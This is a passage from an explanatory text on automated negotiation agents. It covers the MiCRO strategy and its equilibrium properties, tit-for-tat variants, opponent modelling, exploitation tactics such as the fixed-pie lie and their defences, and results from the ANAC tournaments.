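If neither party is indifferent between any two deals, the balance set contains at most two deals. Neither can be dominated, because a deal that both parties liked better would have appeared on both lists sooner. Two MiCRO players with enough time therefore always reach a Pareto-optimal agreement, as long as both prefer the deals in the set to walking away. Neither player has to go more than one place past the middle of their own list, since two lists that each contain more than half of the deals must overlap.

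None of this guarantees that the deal is near the Nash solution, as the added variants of F show. De Jonge therefore gave negotiation problems a balance score, which is low when two MiCRO players reach a deal close to the Nash solution.

### Consistent strategies

De Jonge's equilibrium result covers opponents who are consistent, meaning their moves never contradict the preferences they have already shown. A strategy is inconsistent if it ever makes one of the moves in the table, which uses examples from the bicycle sale.

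| Inconsistent move | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an offer at least as good as one it has itself proposed | Bids 90 euros, then refuses to pay 85 | Asks 85, then refuses a bid of 90 |
| Proposing a deal worse for itself than one the other side has offered | Hears the seller ask 85, then bids 90 | Hears a bid of 90, then asks 85 |
| Accepting a deal worse than one it has refused | Refuses to pay 85, then agrees to 90 | Refuses 90, then agrees to 85 |

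These moves look foolish, but a strategy can be consistent without being sensible or cooperative. For example, a buyer who always bids 40 euros and accepts nothing higher is consistent.

An inconsistent move can also work well against MiCRO. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing among F, G, H and two contracts that are almost worthless to both. Bob plays MiCRO. Ann proposes one of the worthless contracts, and Bob refuses it and offers H. She proposes the other, and he offers G. She has now made two new offers, so when she proposes F, he accepts it, because it is next on his list. She gets 10 instead of 8, but she was inconsistent in turning down G, worth 8 to her, after proposing contracts worth almost nothing. A strategy called Anti-MiCRO is designed to exploit MiCRO.

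### Why a consistent opponent cannot do better

The main theorem is that MiCRO is a best response to itself among consistent strategies. If Bob plays MiCRO, Ann cannot do better than playing it herself without making an inconsistent move, even if she knows his utilities exactly. The theorem holds only if the talks last long enough for both to work down to the balance set, both prefer the deals there to no deal, and waiting costs nothing. A party that loses money with every round may prefer to give way sooner.

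The proof works by counting offers. Suppose Ann wants F instead of G. F is third on Bob's list, and he won't concede that far until she has made at least two different offers. Only F is better for her than G, so at least one of those offers must be G or something worse for her. If she makes that offer before Bob has proposed G, she must accept G when he proposes it, because it is at least as good for her as her own offer. If she makes it afterwards, either she proposes G and he accepts, or she proposes something worse for her than G, which is inconsistent because he has already offered her G. In every case she ends up with G or something she likes less.

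The same reasoning works for longer lists. To bring a MiCRO player down to a deal past the balance set, an opponent has to make more new offers than there are deals it prefers to the balance set, so it has to propose a deal that commits it to accepting something in the set. Knowing Bob's utilities doesn't help Ann, because his replies depend on how many different offers she has made, and she has only a limited number of good ones.

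The result is only approximate when the balance set contains two deals. Suppose both parties have the original four deals to choose from and Bob plays MiCRO. Ann proposes deal 1 and he proposes deal 4. If she then repeats deal 1, he has still made no more offers than he has received, so he proposes deal 3. She proposes deal 2, which is next on his list, and he accepts it. She gets 75 instead of the 50 she would have got with MiCRO, and none of her moves is inconsistent.

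The trick works because a MiCRO player who moves second will make one more new offer than it has received before it stops. It can gain Ann at most one step, because no consistent strategy can get her more than the better of the two deals in the balance set, and no contract on the list lies between those two deals for both parties. The difference between the two deals is 25 points with only four contracts, but it will usually be small on a long list of similar contracts.

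### Running out of time

MiCRO does not take deadlines into account. If Ann and Bob have time for only three offers, she proposes deal 1, he proposes deal 4, and she proposes deal 2. Bob's limit is still 75, so he refuses deal 2, which would have given him 50, and both get nothing. Refusing makes sense while he can still propose deal 3 and expect Ann to take it, but once there is no time for another offer, he does best to accept anything above his reservation value.

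If Bob's program did this, Ann could exploit it by repeating deal 1 until the last moment and relying on him to accept his 25. MiCRO prevents this by not moving first, so a designer who adds an exception for the deadline gives up part of the protection that the theorem describes. How much protection is lost depends on who can make the last offer and whether each side can tell when the end is near.

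Long lists take a lot of time. In the 2022 edition of ANAC, the yearly tournament of negotiating programs, each negotiation had a list of roughly 200 to 10,000 deals and a limit of 60 seconds. With 10,000 deals, two MiCRO players might each need up to 5,001 offers. According to Renting, MiCRO's negotiations that year averaged 4,620 offers. An opponent that takes a tenth of a second to choose each offer can make only 600 in the time, and a MiCRO player facing it will never get much past the 600th place on its own list. MiCRO also doesn't suit problems with too many deals to list. The 2014 competition used negotiations with around 10<sup>30</sup> possible deals, which no computer could sort.

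### Counting with several opponents

With three or more parties, how to choose *n* is less obvious. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* considers counting the different offers each opponent has made and setting *n* to the largest, average or smallest of those counts.

The largest count is easy to exploit. Suppose Ann and Bob both use it, and Cleo keeps repeating her favourite contract. Ann answers Bob's new offers with new offers of her own, and Bob does the same. They go on conceding to each other until one of them proposes a contract that Cleo likes, however bad it is for the two of them. The paper rejects the average for the same reason, although the danger is smaller because Ann and Bob each stop after two offers if Cleo never moves.

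The multilateral version therefore uses the smallest number, so a MiCRO player concedes only as often as its least willing opponent. This protects Ann and Bob from Cleo, but also lets her stop the talks by herself. Zheng and colleagues' five-party simulation also stalled when one party stopped conceding.

Using the smallest number also meant that a negotiation could go on forever. Suppose Ann and Cleo have each made six different offers and Bob has made five. Ann is ahead of Bob, so she repeats an old offer. Bob is about to make a sixth offer but likes Ann's better, so he accepts hers. Cleo refuses it and, since she is also ahead of Bob, repeats one of her own. Nobody has proposed anything new, so the counts are unchanged and the three can keep repeating these moves.

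The solution is to count the deals that a party has proposed or accepted. Bob's acceptance then raises his count to six, and Ann and Cleo can concede again. The change is reasonable because accepting a deal commits Bob as much as proposing it would. The change makes no difference with two parties, because an acceptance ends the negotiation. With the new count, if every party plays MiCRO, no two parties' counts ever differ by more than one.

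### MiCRO under the monotonic concession protocol

MiCRO's offers are not monotonic in the usual sense. Each new offer is no better for MiCRO than the one before, so it is at most an egocentric concession. In Ann's flour negotiation, her second-best package was daily delivery at 300 euros, which Bob liked less than her best. A MiCRO player would propose it anyway and count it as a concession. When the player has nothing new to offer, it repeats a random earlier offer, so it may go back from its latest offer to its first.

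The first difficulty disappears if all the deals are Pareto-optimal, and a designer can remove the second by making MiCRO repeat only its latest offer. With the four original deals and simultaneous offers, two players using this version would both concede in every round. They would cross in round 3 and toss a coin between deals 2 and 3, which is worth 62.5 to each. But against a stubborn opponent, MiCRO soon stops conceding, and the standstill rule ends the talks.

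### A benchmark for other strategies

De Jonge intended MiCRO as a tool for judging how difficult test problems are and how good other strategies are, not for use in real negotiations. Competition problems usually have a modest number of deals, and a party's utility is a weighted sum of its scores on the separate issues. If a strategy that learns nothing about its opponent does as well on them as programs built around opponent models, the problems may be too simple for modelling to help. Renting found that MiCRO formed an equilibrium among the programs entered in 2022, meaning that a company whose rival used it would not gain by choosing another entry. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* repeats de Jonge's advice that anyone testing a new strategy on such problems should at least compare it with MiCRO.

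A real baker would also find it frustrating to negotiate with MiCRO. Ann would have to rank every possible contract before the talks began. Bob would receive hundreds of slightly different proposals, many of them worse for him than the last, and would have to make a new proposal of his own each time he wanted her to concede.

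## What can an opponent gain by modelling a tit-for-tat player?

An opponent can learn about MiCRO and the plain imitative tactics, even though they learn nothing about the opponent. In their survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) note that opponents who have seen enough of a program's past negotiations can exploit it if it never adapts. Tit-for-tat is harder to exploit than most fixed rules because each reply depends on what the opponent has just given up.

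The survey covers the opponent models that researchers built between about 1997 and 2014. All of them estimate some combination of four things.

| What the model estimates | What the opponent can do with it | How the model usually learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Which offers the other side would accept, including its reservation value | Push as far as the limit | By extending the other side's concessions forward, or from a record of offers that people accepted before |
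| Its deadline | Stall until it has to give way | From the same concession curve |
| Its preferences | Find packages that please it and cost little | By assuming that it gives way first on the issues it values least |
| Its strategy for making offers | Predict the next offer | By fitting a known formula, or with neural networks and other forecasting methods |

Many of these models use Bayesian learning. Zeng and Sycara's method, the oldest and most popular way to estimate a reservation price, starts with a list of possible prices and revises their probabilities after each offer. Suppose a buyer thinks a seller's lowest price is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80 euros. If the seller asks for 75, the buyer can rule out 80. If 60 and 70 remain equally likely, the buyer's estimate falls from 70 to 65.

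A program can learn from many more offers than a person can, because programs can exchange thousands in less than a minute, whereas people may exchange only ten in a negotiation.

### Waiting out a clock

Modelling an opponent is most useful when the opponent's concessions depend on time. Suppose a seller opens at 100 euros and will come down to a reservation price of 60 over an hour, slowly at first. The asking price is 97.50 after 15 minutes and 90 after 30. A buyer who knows the usual formula can work out the remaining prices from these offers. The drop quadrupled when the time doubled, so it grows with the square of the time. The drop after an hour will therefore be four times the 10-euro drop after 30 minutes, which takes the price to 60.

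The buyer can repeat a bid of 40 euros for 59 minutes and then accept the asking price of about 61. If the buyer had instead raised the bid steadily from 40 towards a limit of 90, they would have agreed on 77.50 after 45 minutes.

The calculation is less certain if the buyer doesn't know the seller's deadline, because the same two asking prices also fit a seller who has only 54 minutes and will not go below 67.60. Some methods in the survey use this link between deadline and reservation value to derive one from the other. Baarslag and colleagues point out that stalling works only for the party with the later deadline.

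A buyer gains nothing by waiting for a tit-for-tat seller to concede. If the buyer keeps offering 40, the seller keeps asking for 100, and they get no closer to a deal. Under the monotonic concession protocol, the talks would end after one such round.

The buyer can still discover how the seller copies. If a rise from 40 to 44 brings the price down to 96, the seller copies amounts, and if the price falls to about 91, the seller copies percentages. Hou's method automates this kind of inference by testing whether an opponent's offers depend on time, on the other side's behaviour or on resources. Once the buyer knows how the seller copies, they can work out the meeting point, about 70 euros for amounts or about 63 for percentages, and save time by offering it immediately, but this doesn't lower the price.

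Tit-for-tat players with a special rule for the deadline are an exception. Near the deadline, the Nice Tit for Tat agent accepts an offer if it expects no better one, and it has no reason to expect one from an opponent who has stopped conceding. An opponent can therefore gain by holding out against this agent in the last moments, though not earlier.

### An extreme first offer

The meeting point depends on the opening offers, so an opponent who understands tit-for-tat will choose their opening carefully. If the seller opens at 100 euros and matches the buyer's concessions in euros, each euro the buyer takes off the opening bid lowers the final price by 50 cents. A low opening is even more effective if the seller matches concessions in percentages.

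| Buyer's opening bid | Final price if the seller copies amounts | Final price if the seller copies percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 63 |
| 30 | 65 | 55 |
| 20 | 60 | 45 |

The seller's reservation price limits the gain. If it is 65 euros and the seller copies the size of each concession, a buyer who opens at 30 gets a deal at exactly 65. If the buyer opens at 20, the seller stops at 65 when the buyer has reached 55, and the buyer has to concede the last 10 euros without getting anything in return. A buyer who models the reservation price can therefore work out how low to open. A very low bid may also make the seller walk out.

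A seller who expects this can exaggerate too. Against an opening of 20, an opening of 120 brings the meeting point back to 70. Under alternating offers, whoever opens second can exaggerate in response to the other's opening, whereas in the monotonic concession protocol both parties open at the same time. A fixed list of deals also limits exaggeration, because neither party can open with anything better than their best deal on the list. Ann and Bob already open with their best deals, 1 and 4.

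The Nice Tit for Tat agent is much less sensitive to the opening offer. It measures Bob's concession as the fraction of the distance he has covered from his first offer to the estimated Nash point. Suppose that point is worth 80 to Ann. If Bob opens with an offer worth 0 to her, an offer of 40 covers half of the distance, and if he opens at 20, it covers a third. Either way, he covers the full distance only when he offers her 80, which is also when her demand reaches 80. A bad opening therefore slows the talks without changing the deal. But the agent has to estimate the Nash point from Bob's offers, so he can influence the estimate.

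### Misstating what matters

In the negotiation over price and delivery schedule, Ann puts 80 of her 100 points on the price and Bob puts 80 of his on the schedule. Suppose Ann uses the Nice Tit for Tat agent, and Bob wants the agent to estimate that he cares mostly about the price, as she does.

Bob can do this without saying anything, because the agent's model assumes that he concedes at a roughly constant rate. Suppose it assumes that he loses about 5 points with each step. Bob would lose 20 points by giving up the whole price, so if he were honest he would do it in four equal steps. Instead he takes sixteen, losing only 1.25 points each time. The model still counts each step as 5 points, so it estimates that the whole price is worth 80 to him.

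If both parties seem to have the same priorities, each party's gain appears to be the other's loss, and the Nash point appears to be an even split worth 50 points to Ann. The agent then behaves like a plain mirroring program. After ten steps it accepts five eighths of the price and none of the schedule, which gives Ann 50 points and Bob 87.5. In practice, the model would also give some weight to other guesses about Bob's preferences, so his lie would probably only partly work.

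The Nice Mirroring Strategy, which Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov designed in 2009, also combines tit-for-tat with a learned model, which it uses to detect exploitation. With an accurate model, Ann could see how little Bob loses by conceding on price and respond with a concession that loses her equally little. But she learns the model from the same offers, so Bob's small steps could mislead her here too.

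A party can also lie openly about its preferences, as Finn did about his letters.

### The fixed-pie lie

*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) studies which false preferences a liar should claim when the other side wants a fair and efficient deal. In its example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at 5 dollars, while she values each apple at 10 dollars and the oranges at nothing. If both are honest, she takes two apples and he takes the rest, so each gets 20 dollars' worth. If she claims to like all the fruit equally, three apples for her and three oranges for him looks like an even split, but she gets 30 dollars' worth and he gets 15.

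Gratch and colleagues use the term "fixed-pie lie" for pretending to have the same preferences as the other side. The name refers to negotiators' common bias of assuming from the start that the other side's interests are the exact opposite of their own, as if they were sharing a pie of fixed size, so the lie confirms what the victim already expects.

In one model, each party ranks *N* issues, giving *N* points to the most important and 1 to the least. If a liar knows the other side's ranking and all issues can be divided in the same way, the optimal lie is to copy that ranking. With five issues and exactly opposite rankings, two honest negotiators can each take their two favourite issues and half of the middle one, for 10.5 of 15 points each. A liar can keep 12.75 points and leave the other side with 7.5, in what looks like an even split.

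Gratch and colleagues checked all 14,400 combinations of two rankings of five issues and found that lying never left the liar worse off than honesty. When the issues could be divided continuously, lying always helped unless the two rankings were identical.

The liar usually doesn't know the other player's ranking and has to ask for it. Gratch and colleagues assumed that people answer honestly but expect the same kind of answer in return, so each question commits the liar to another statement. They simulated a negotiation with opposite rankings in which a program asked between one and ten questions and then made one final offer. The fixed-pie lie earned more than honesty after only a few questions and did best when the program had asked enough to know the whole ranking, but honesty sometimes earned more when the number of questions was between these two points.

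They then tested the lie on 75 people recruited online. Each read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit, imagined being one of the negotiators, and decided whether to accept the other's offer. The three versions of the dialogue had the same offer and differed only in the other negotiator's statements about preferences.

| What the other negotiator said | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
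|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed to share the reader's preferences | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Stated true preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Asked questions and revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

People judged the offer partly by what they thought the other side was getting. The honest negotiator revealed that the offer gave one side most of the gains, and readers liked it less. The differences in trust were too small to be meaningful. The participants had no real stake and could not make a counter-offer, so the experiment shows that the lie is convincing, but not how well it works over several rounds of bargaining. Nazari and Gratch, in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, later tested the model on a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and found support for it.

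A counter-offer is also the best defence that Gratch and colleagues suggest. The victim proposes a different deal that would be worth as much to the other side if its statements were true. In the fruit example, the man offers to take all the apples and leave her the oranges. She has said she would like this equally well, so she must either accept a bad deal or contradict herself.

Ann can use the same test on Bob before she accepts his offer to give her five eighths of the price. She proposes that he take five eighths of the price and leave her the rest and the whole schedule. This is also worth 50 to her, so she loses nothing by proposing it. The modelled Bob would value it at 50, the same as his own offer, but the real Bob would value it at only 12.5.

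### Offers made to be refused

An opponent can also exploit an imitator by making offers it does not intend to keep. Suppose a seller who opens at 100 euros copies every rise in the buyer's bid but ignores every fall. The buyer bids 40 and then 50, and the seller comes down to 90. The buyer goes back to 40 and then up to 50 again, and the seller comes down to 80. After five such rises the seller is asking 50, and the buyer has never bid more than that. If the seller had copied the falls too, it would be asking 90 whenever the buyer bid 50, and further equal concessions would bring them together at 70. The monotonic concession protocol prevents this by forbidding the buyer to go back to 40.

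MiCRO ignores the size of a concession, so misstated preferences don't affect it. Anti-MiCRO exploits MiCRO by making offers it doesn't intend to honour, to get MiCRO to reply.

For example, if a sale price can be any whole number of euros from 1 to 100, two MiCRO players would settle on 50 or 51. Suppose the seller plays MiCRO and would go as low as 20, and the buyer wants to pay only 30. The seller will accept 30 after 70 other bids, so the buyer needs 70 different bids that the seller will refuse.

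| Buyer's new bids | Amounts | Seller's asking price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | 71, 70, 69 and so on down to 31 | Falls from 100 to 60 |
| 42 to 70 | 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 29 | Falls from 59 to 31 |
| 71 | 30 | Seller accepts 30 |

The buyer has to make its high bids early, while the seller is still asking much more. By the time the asking price has fallen to 71, the buyer no longer wants to pay its first bid, yet it keeps refusing prices below that bid. This makes the strategy inconsistent, so the theorem that protects MiCRO against consistent opponents doesn't apply.

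To do this safely, the buyer has to know that the seller plays MiCRO. A time-dependent seller who had already come down to 70 would accept a bid of 71 at once, and the buyer would pay 20 euros more than with honest play. The buyer also has to know how the seller ranks the offers, or the seller might accept one of them. The ranking is obvious when only the price is negotiated, but for packages the buyer needs a model of the seller's preferences, and any error in it could lead to a deal the buyer never wanted. The buyer also needs time for 71 bids, about 20 more than with honest play.

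The seller has several possible defences. The seller could stop conceding as soon as the buyer refuses a price that the buyer has already offered. The seller can see this when the asking price reaches 71, but in a negotiation over packages such a contradiction is usually hidden. A rule could also keep old offers open. The seller could then accept the first bid of 71 as soon as the asking price had fallen that far, and the buyer would lose by having made it. Finally, the seller could count a bid as new only if it beats every earlier one, so that the bids from 70 down to 31 would earn no concessions.

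These defences are weaker when the list contains deals that are almost worthless to both sides, like the two extra contracts that brought Ann her favourite, F, instead of G. Keeping such an offer open does not help Bob, because he would never want to accept it. Counting only improvements doesn't stop Ann either, since she can propose the contract that is worse for Bob, then the other, then F. Each offer is better for Bob than the last, so the ban on retreat allows it too. Counting only improvements would also hurt honest MiCRO players, whose next-best package may be worse for the other side.

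The agreement test of the monotonic concession protocol would end this scheme immediately. When Ann proposes a contract that is nearly worthless to her and Bob proposes H, his offer is better for her than her own demand, so they have a deal on H. But only Ann knows that she prefers H, and a referee who cannot see her utilities has to rely on what she reports.

Insincere offers can also mislead opponent models. Baarslag and colleagues describe two methods for predicting what an opponent will accept, one by Oshrat and colleagues and one by Fang and colleagues, that assume an opponent would accept any offer it makes. A program using either method would conclude from the bids of 71 that the buyer was willing to pay 71.

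### A tree search against two imitators

Buron and colleagues tested an opponent-modelling program against tit-for-tat. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by programs that play Go. Before each offer, it simulates about 50,000 ways the talks might continue and uses the results to choose the most promising offer. One model predicts the opponent's next offers from its earlier ones, and another uses Bayesian learning to estimate the opponent's preferences. The program never considers asking for less than the best offer it has received.

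The negotiations had ten issues with ten possible values each, giving 10 billion possible packages, and the two sides had very different preferences. The deadline was too distant for any negotiation to reach. Each pair of programs played 20 negotiations with each assignment of roles. The plain tit-for-tat program computed how much the opponent's last move had changed its own utility, added that change to its previous demand, and offered a package close to the new target.

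The tree-search program earned more than plain tit-for-tat, in negotiations that lasted about 34 offers on average. It did less well against tit-for-tat than against a program that made random offers, so copying gave some protection. Buron and colleagues did not run the tree search without the models, so the test doesn't isolate the models' contribution. Plain tit-for-tat also chose its packages from 10,000 random ones without considering the other side's preferences, so it may have earned less partly because its offers were poor.

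The tree-search program's negotiations with the Nice Tit for Tat agent never ended. The agent overestimated the Nash point, so it demanded more than it could reasonably expect, and the program did not concede enough to satisfy it. Buron and colleagues had also replaced the agent's deadline-based acceptance rule with a simpler one. Under these conditions the program could not exploit the agent, but neither side got a deal, which Buron and colleagues call a draw.

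Modelling an opponent does not guarantee an advantage in competitions. MiCRO, which does not model its opponents, scored better than the strongest entrants of four ANAC tournaments in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*. The multilateral version, which also does not model its opponents, did better than three past winners in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*.

### Reasoning about what the other side believes

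An exact copier has no beliefs that an opponent could change, but the Nice Tit for Tat agent estimates Bob's preferences. His small steps on price work because he considers how the agent will interpret them. Psychologists call this reasoning theory of mind. A negotiator with first-order theory of mind considers what the other side wants. A negotiator with second-order theory of mind also considers what the other side thinks the negotiator wants.

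De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, tested how much each level helps in Colored Trails, a two-player board game on a grid of 25 coloured tiles. Each player starts in the centre with four coloured chips and has to reach a goal tile that the other player doesn't know. Moving to a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. A player earns 100 points for each step towards the goal, another 500 for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. The players take turns proposing chip exchanges until they agree or one withdraws.

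Suppose Ann's goal is three steps away, and she has chips for only the first two steps plus two spare chips. Without a trade, she scores 200 for the steps and 100 for the spare chips, or 300 in all. If Bob gives her the chip she needs for one spare chip, she reaches the goal and scores 850. If he doesn't need the chip he gives her, he loses nothing by the swap. But if he guesses how much it is worth to her, he can demand both spare chips, since she would still gain 500. She therefore has to reveal enough to get the right chip, but may want to hide how badly she needs it.

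De Weerd and colleagues simulated such negotiations between programs with different levels of theory of mind, on a new board each time. The simplest programs learned from experience which offers their partners tended to accept, rather than copying concessions as tit-for-tat does. First-order theory of mind helped only a little, but second-order theory of mind helped greatly because it let programs consider how to communicate their interests through their offers. Such communication can help both sides, so the gain may come partly from better exchanges and partly from taking a larger share.

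People who played against the programs used second-order reasoning, without being told to, when their partner was capable of it. Reasoning at higher levels seems to add little. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), de Weerd and colleagues found no significant benefit beyond the second level in their tests of negotiation and repeated rock-paper-scissors. The survey also cites an estimate that people in experimental games reason about one and a half levels deep on average.

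## How has tit-for-tat scored in tournaments against learning opponents?

Researchers have tested tit-for-tat and MiCRO in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), where many other entrants learn about their opponents. According to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2010–2015*, its founders wanted to encourage programs that can negotiate in varied circumstances and to compare their strategies objectively.

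In the classic set-up, two programs negotiate over several issues. Each has a utility function, hidden from the other, that scores every possible deal between 0 and 1. They take turns making offers for up to 180 seconds, and if they fail to agree in that time, each gets its reservation value. In some problems, a deal also loses value as the talks go on. Every program plays every other on every problem, and each pair then swaps roles and plays again, because one side of a problem may be easier than the other.

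In some years, programs could learn from one negotiation to the next as well as model the opponent during a negotiation. The 2013 competition let programs store information but hid the names of their opponents. The 2021 and 2022 competitions revealed the names, so a program could adapt to a particular opponent.

### Average scores and equilibria

ANAC ranks programs by their average utility over all their negotiations, which treats every opponent as equally likely. De Jonge considers this unrealistic in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, since few people would keep using a program they knew was weak. The alternative is to treat the table of results as a game in which two companies each choose a program to negotiate for them, and to look for equilibria, meaning programs that are a best reply to themselves.

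The two methods can give different results, as with three of the programs from 2022. The scores come from Renting, who reran that year's tournament and also had each program play against itself. Each row gives one program's average utility against the three possible opponents.

| Program | Against ChargingBoul | Against MiCRO | Against ThirdAgent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.830 |
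| MiCRO | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.719 | 0.787 |
| ThirdAgent | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.648 | 0.625 |

ChargingBoul has the best average because it scores so highly against ThirdAgent. But no company would choose ThirdAgent, since ChargingBoul scores higher than it does against all three opponents. Once ThirdAgent is excluded, MiCRO scores higher than ChargingBoul against both remaining programs. MiCRO against MiCRO is therefore the only equilibrium.

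Equilibrium analysis assumes that companies are perfectly rational and know the whole table, and a new program could upset the equilibrium. There may also be several equilibria, or none in which each company picks a single program. Rankings by average score have a weakness too, because they depend on which programs take part. Renting ranked the programs in all 524,268 groups of two or more that the 19 programs of 2022 could form, and every program would have won in at least one group.

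### The Nice Tit for Tat agent in 2011

The Nice Tit for Tat agent was one of eight finalists in 2011 but finished outside the top places. The winner was HardHeaded, a fairly simple and inflexible program with many fixed settings.

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, proposed a way to compare how much different programs give away. Baarslag (2016), in *Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents*, applied it to the entrants of 2010 and 2011. If *m* is the lowest utility that a program demanded for itself and *f* is what it would get from the other side's favourite deal, its concession rate is

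(1 − *m*) / (1 − *f*)

with a maximum of 1. In the original negotiation over four deals, Ann's rate is 0 if she never moves from deal 1, one third if she goes as far as deal 2, and 1 if she offers Bob his favourite, deal 4.

Baarslag measured each program's rate against two simple opponents, a soft one that lowers its demand steadily until the deadline and a stubborn one that repeats its favourite deal throughout. The table shows some of the results. The 2010 programs played on two problems and the 2011 programs on eight, so figures from different years are only roughly comparable.

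| Program | Year | Concession rate against the soft opponent | Concession rate against the stubborn opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tit-for-tat, added for comparison | 2010 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Agent K, the winner | 2010 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | 2011 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| HardHeaded, the winner | 2011 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Gahboninho, a finalist | 2011 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Boulware, added for comparison | 2011 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

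A program that matches its opponent should concede to a soft opponent and hold firm against a stubborn one. The simple tit-for-tat program did this, and Baarslag classes it as the only matcher in the 2010 group. In their description of the Nice Tit for Tat agent, Baarslag and colleagues say that it was also the only program in its tournament to match its opponent, but the 2011 figures do not support this, because the agent conceded most of the way to an opponent that never moved.

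Its low rate against the soft opponent is easier to reconcile with tit-for-tat, because the agent never concedes past the Nash point. In the negotiation over price and delivery, that point is worth 80 of Ann's 100 points and Bob's favourite package is worth nothing to her, so even an agent that conceded all the way to the Nash point would have a rate of only 0.2. A program that mirrors concessions in its own utility would go down to 50, a rate of 0.5. The rate of 0.88 against the stubborn opponent is harder to explain, since an agent that only reciprocated would have stayed near 0. The competition version probably had some other reason to concede, such as an approaching deadline.

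### Why matching costs points

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 points, and Bob's program lowers its demand steadily from 100 to 0 over the 180 seconds. If Ann copies its concessions, they meet at 50 points each after 90 seconds. If she refuses anything below 95, she gets 95 after 171 seconds. Bob's program would make the same concessions either way, so Ann gains nothing by conceding in return.

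Baarslag's results for 2011 show the same pattern. Against the soft opponent, a program's concession rate accounted for 86 percent of the variation in its utility, and programs that conceded less earned more. HardHeaded conceded less than any other entrant and scored very well.

Against the stubborn opponent, programs that conceded more tended to earn more, because the only alternative to giving in was no deal. The relationship was much weaker, and the concession rate accounted for only 20 percent of the variation. Plain tit-for-tat therefore does badly against both opponents, since it settles for too little from the soft one and reaches no deal with the stubborn one. In a tournament, however, giving in also gives a rival a very good score.

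HardHeaded benefited because most of the other finalists adapted to their opponents to some extent, and a program that adapts to a stubborn rival ends up accepting the rival's terms. De Jonge likewise argues that stubbornness is the best reply in any tournament where every opponent adapts, whereas if every opponent follows a fixed curve, the best reply is to predict how far each will concede and wait. Tit-for-tat is meant to persuade an adaptive opponent to concede, so it gains nothing from an opponent whose concessions depend only on the clock.

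Learning did not guarantee success either. *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, reports that the top three programs of both 2010 and 2011 did not model their opponents, yet beat programs that did. This claim needs some qualification, because the same paper includes a model of the opponent's preferences taken from HardHeaded. According to the paper, modelling may not help because the model may be wrong and because updating it takes time in which the program could have made more offers.

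### MiCRO against the leading programs of four years

MiCRO, which answers every new offer with a new offer, has done better than the Nice Tit for Tat agent. De Jonge ran MiCRO against the top three or four programs from each of four competitions, with the usual 180 seconds per negotiation. The earlier entrants used techniques such as Bayesian learning, reinforcement learning and Gaussian processes, a statistical method for predicting an opponent's future concessions. One of the 2013 opponents, MetaAgent, used a trained classifier to choose among earlier entrants' strategies after seeing the problem and the opponent's first few offers.

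In the table, the last two columns leave out the games in which a program played against itself.

| Opponents from | MiCRO against itself | Best score of any rival against MiCRO | MiCRO's average | Best rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.663 | 0.66 (AgentLG) |
| 2013 | 0.745 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 (MetaAgent) |
| 2018 | 0.745 | 0.686 | 0.641 | 0.636 (Beta One) |
| 2019 | 0.753 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 (Agent GG) |

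MiCRO tied for first place on average score in 2012 and 2019 and was slightly ahead in the other two years. Its lead is much clearer in the equilibrium analysis, where it was the only equilibrium choice in three of the four groups. In the 2012 group, a company whose rival used MiCRO would have scored 0.790 by also using MiCRO and at most 0.643 with any other program.

The exception was 2018, when Beta One was also an equilibrium choice. Two copies of Beta One earned 0.708 each, while a company that switched to MiCRO would have earned 0.685. Its opponent, still using Beta One, would have earned 0.686, so neither program took advantage of the other. Both companies would have preferred the equilibrium with two copies of MiCRO, which earned 0.745 each. In a third equilibrium, each company picked MiCRO with a probability of 28 percent and Beta One otherwise, but earned an average of only 0.702.

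The comparisons with the 2012 and 2013 entrants are the fairest, because those programs were built for two-party negotiations in which they fully knew their own preferences. The 2018 programs were built for three-party negotiations. The 2019 programs were built to work with incomplete information about their own preferences, but de Jonge gave them a full ranking. One of them crashed on problems with more than 1,000 possible deals, so the 2019 comparison used only the 12 smallest problems.

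Although MiCRO concedes in small steps, two copies of it always agreed within 80 seconds on the largest problem, which had 390,625 possible deals. MiCRO can make offers very quickly because it has no opponent model to update.

### Ninth place and the best equilibrium in 2022

De Jonge entered MiCRO in the 2022 competition, where 11 of the 19 programs learned from one negotiation to the next. Each program negotiated with every other program 50 times in a row, always on a new problem. De Jonge did not expect MiCRO to win. In *MiCRO Agent 2022*, the short report submitted with the program, de Jonge (2022) wrote that MiCRO is hard to exploit but cannot exploit weaker opponents, so other programs may earn more points against those opponents.

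MiCRO came 9th. In Renting's rerun, which included a repaired version of a faulty program, it came 10th, averaging 0.640 against 0.739 for the top program, ChargingBoul. Yet MiCRO was again the best equilibrium choice. Two copies scored 0.820 each, compared with 0.767 for two copies of SuperAgent, the only other program that was a best reply to itself. Renting also found 21 equilibria in which companies choose at random among several programs, all worth less than the MiCRO and SuperAgent equilibria.

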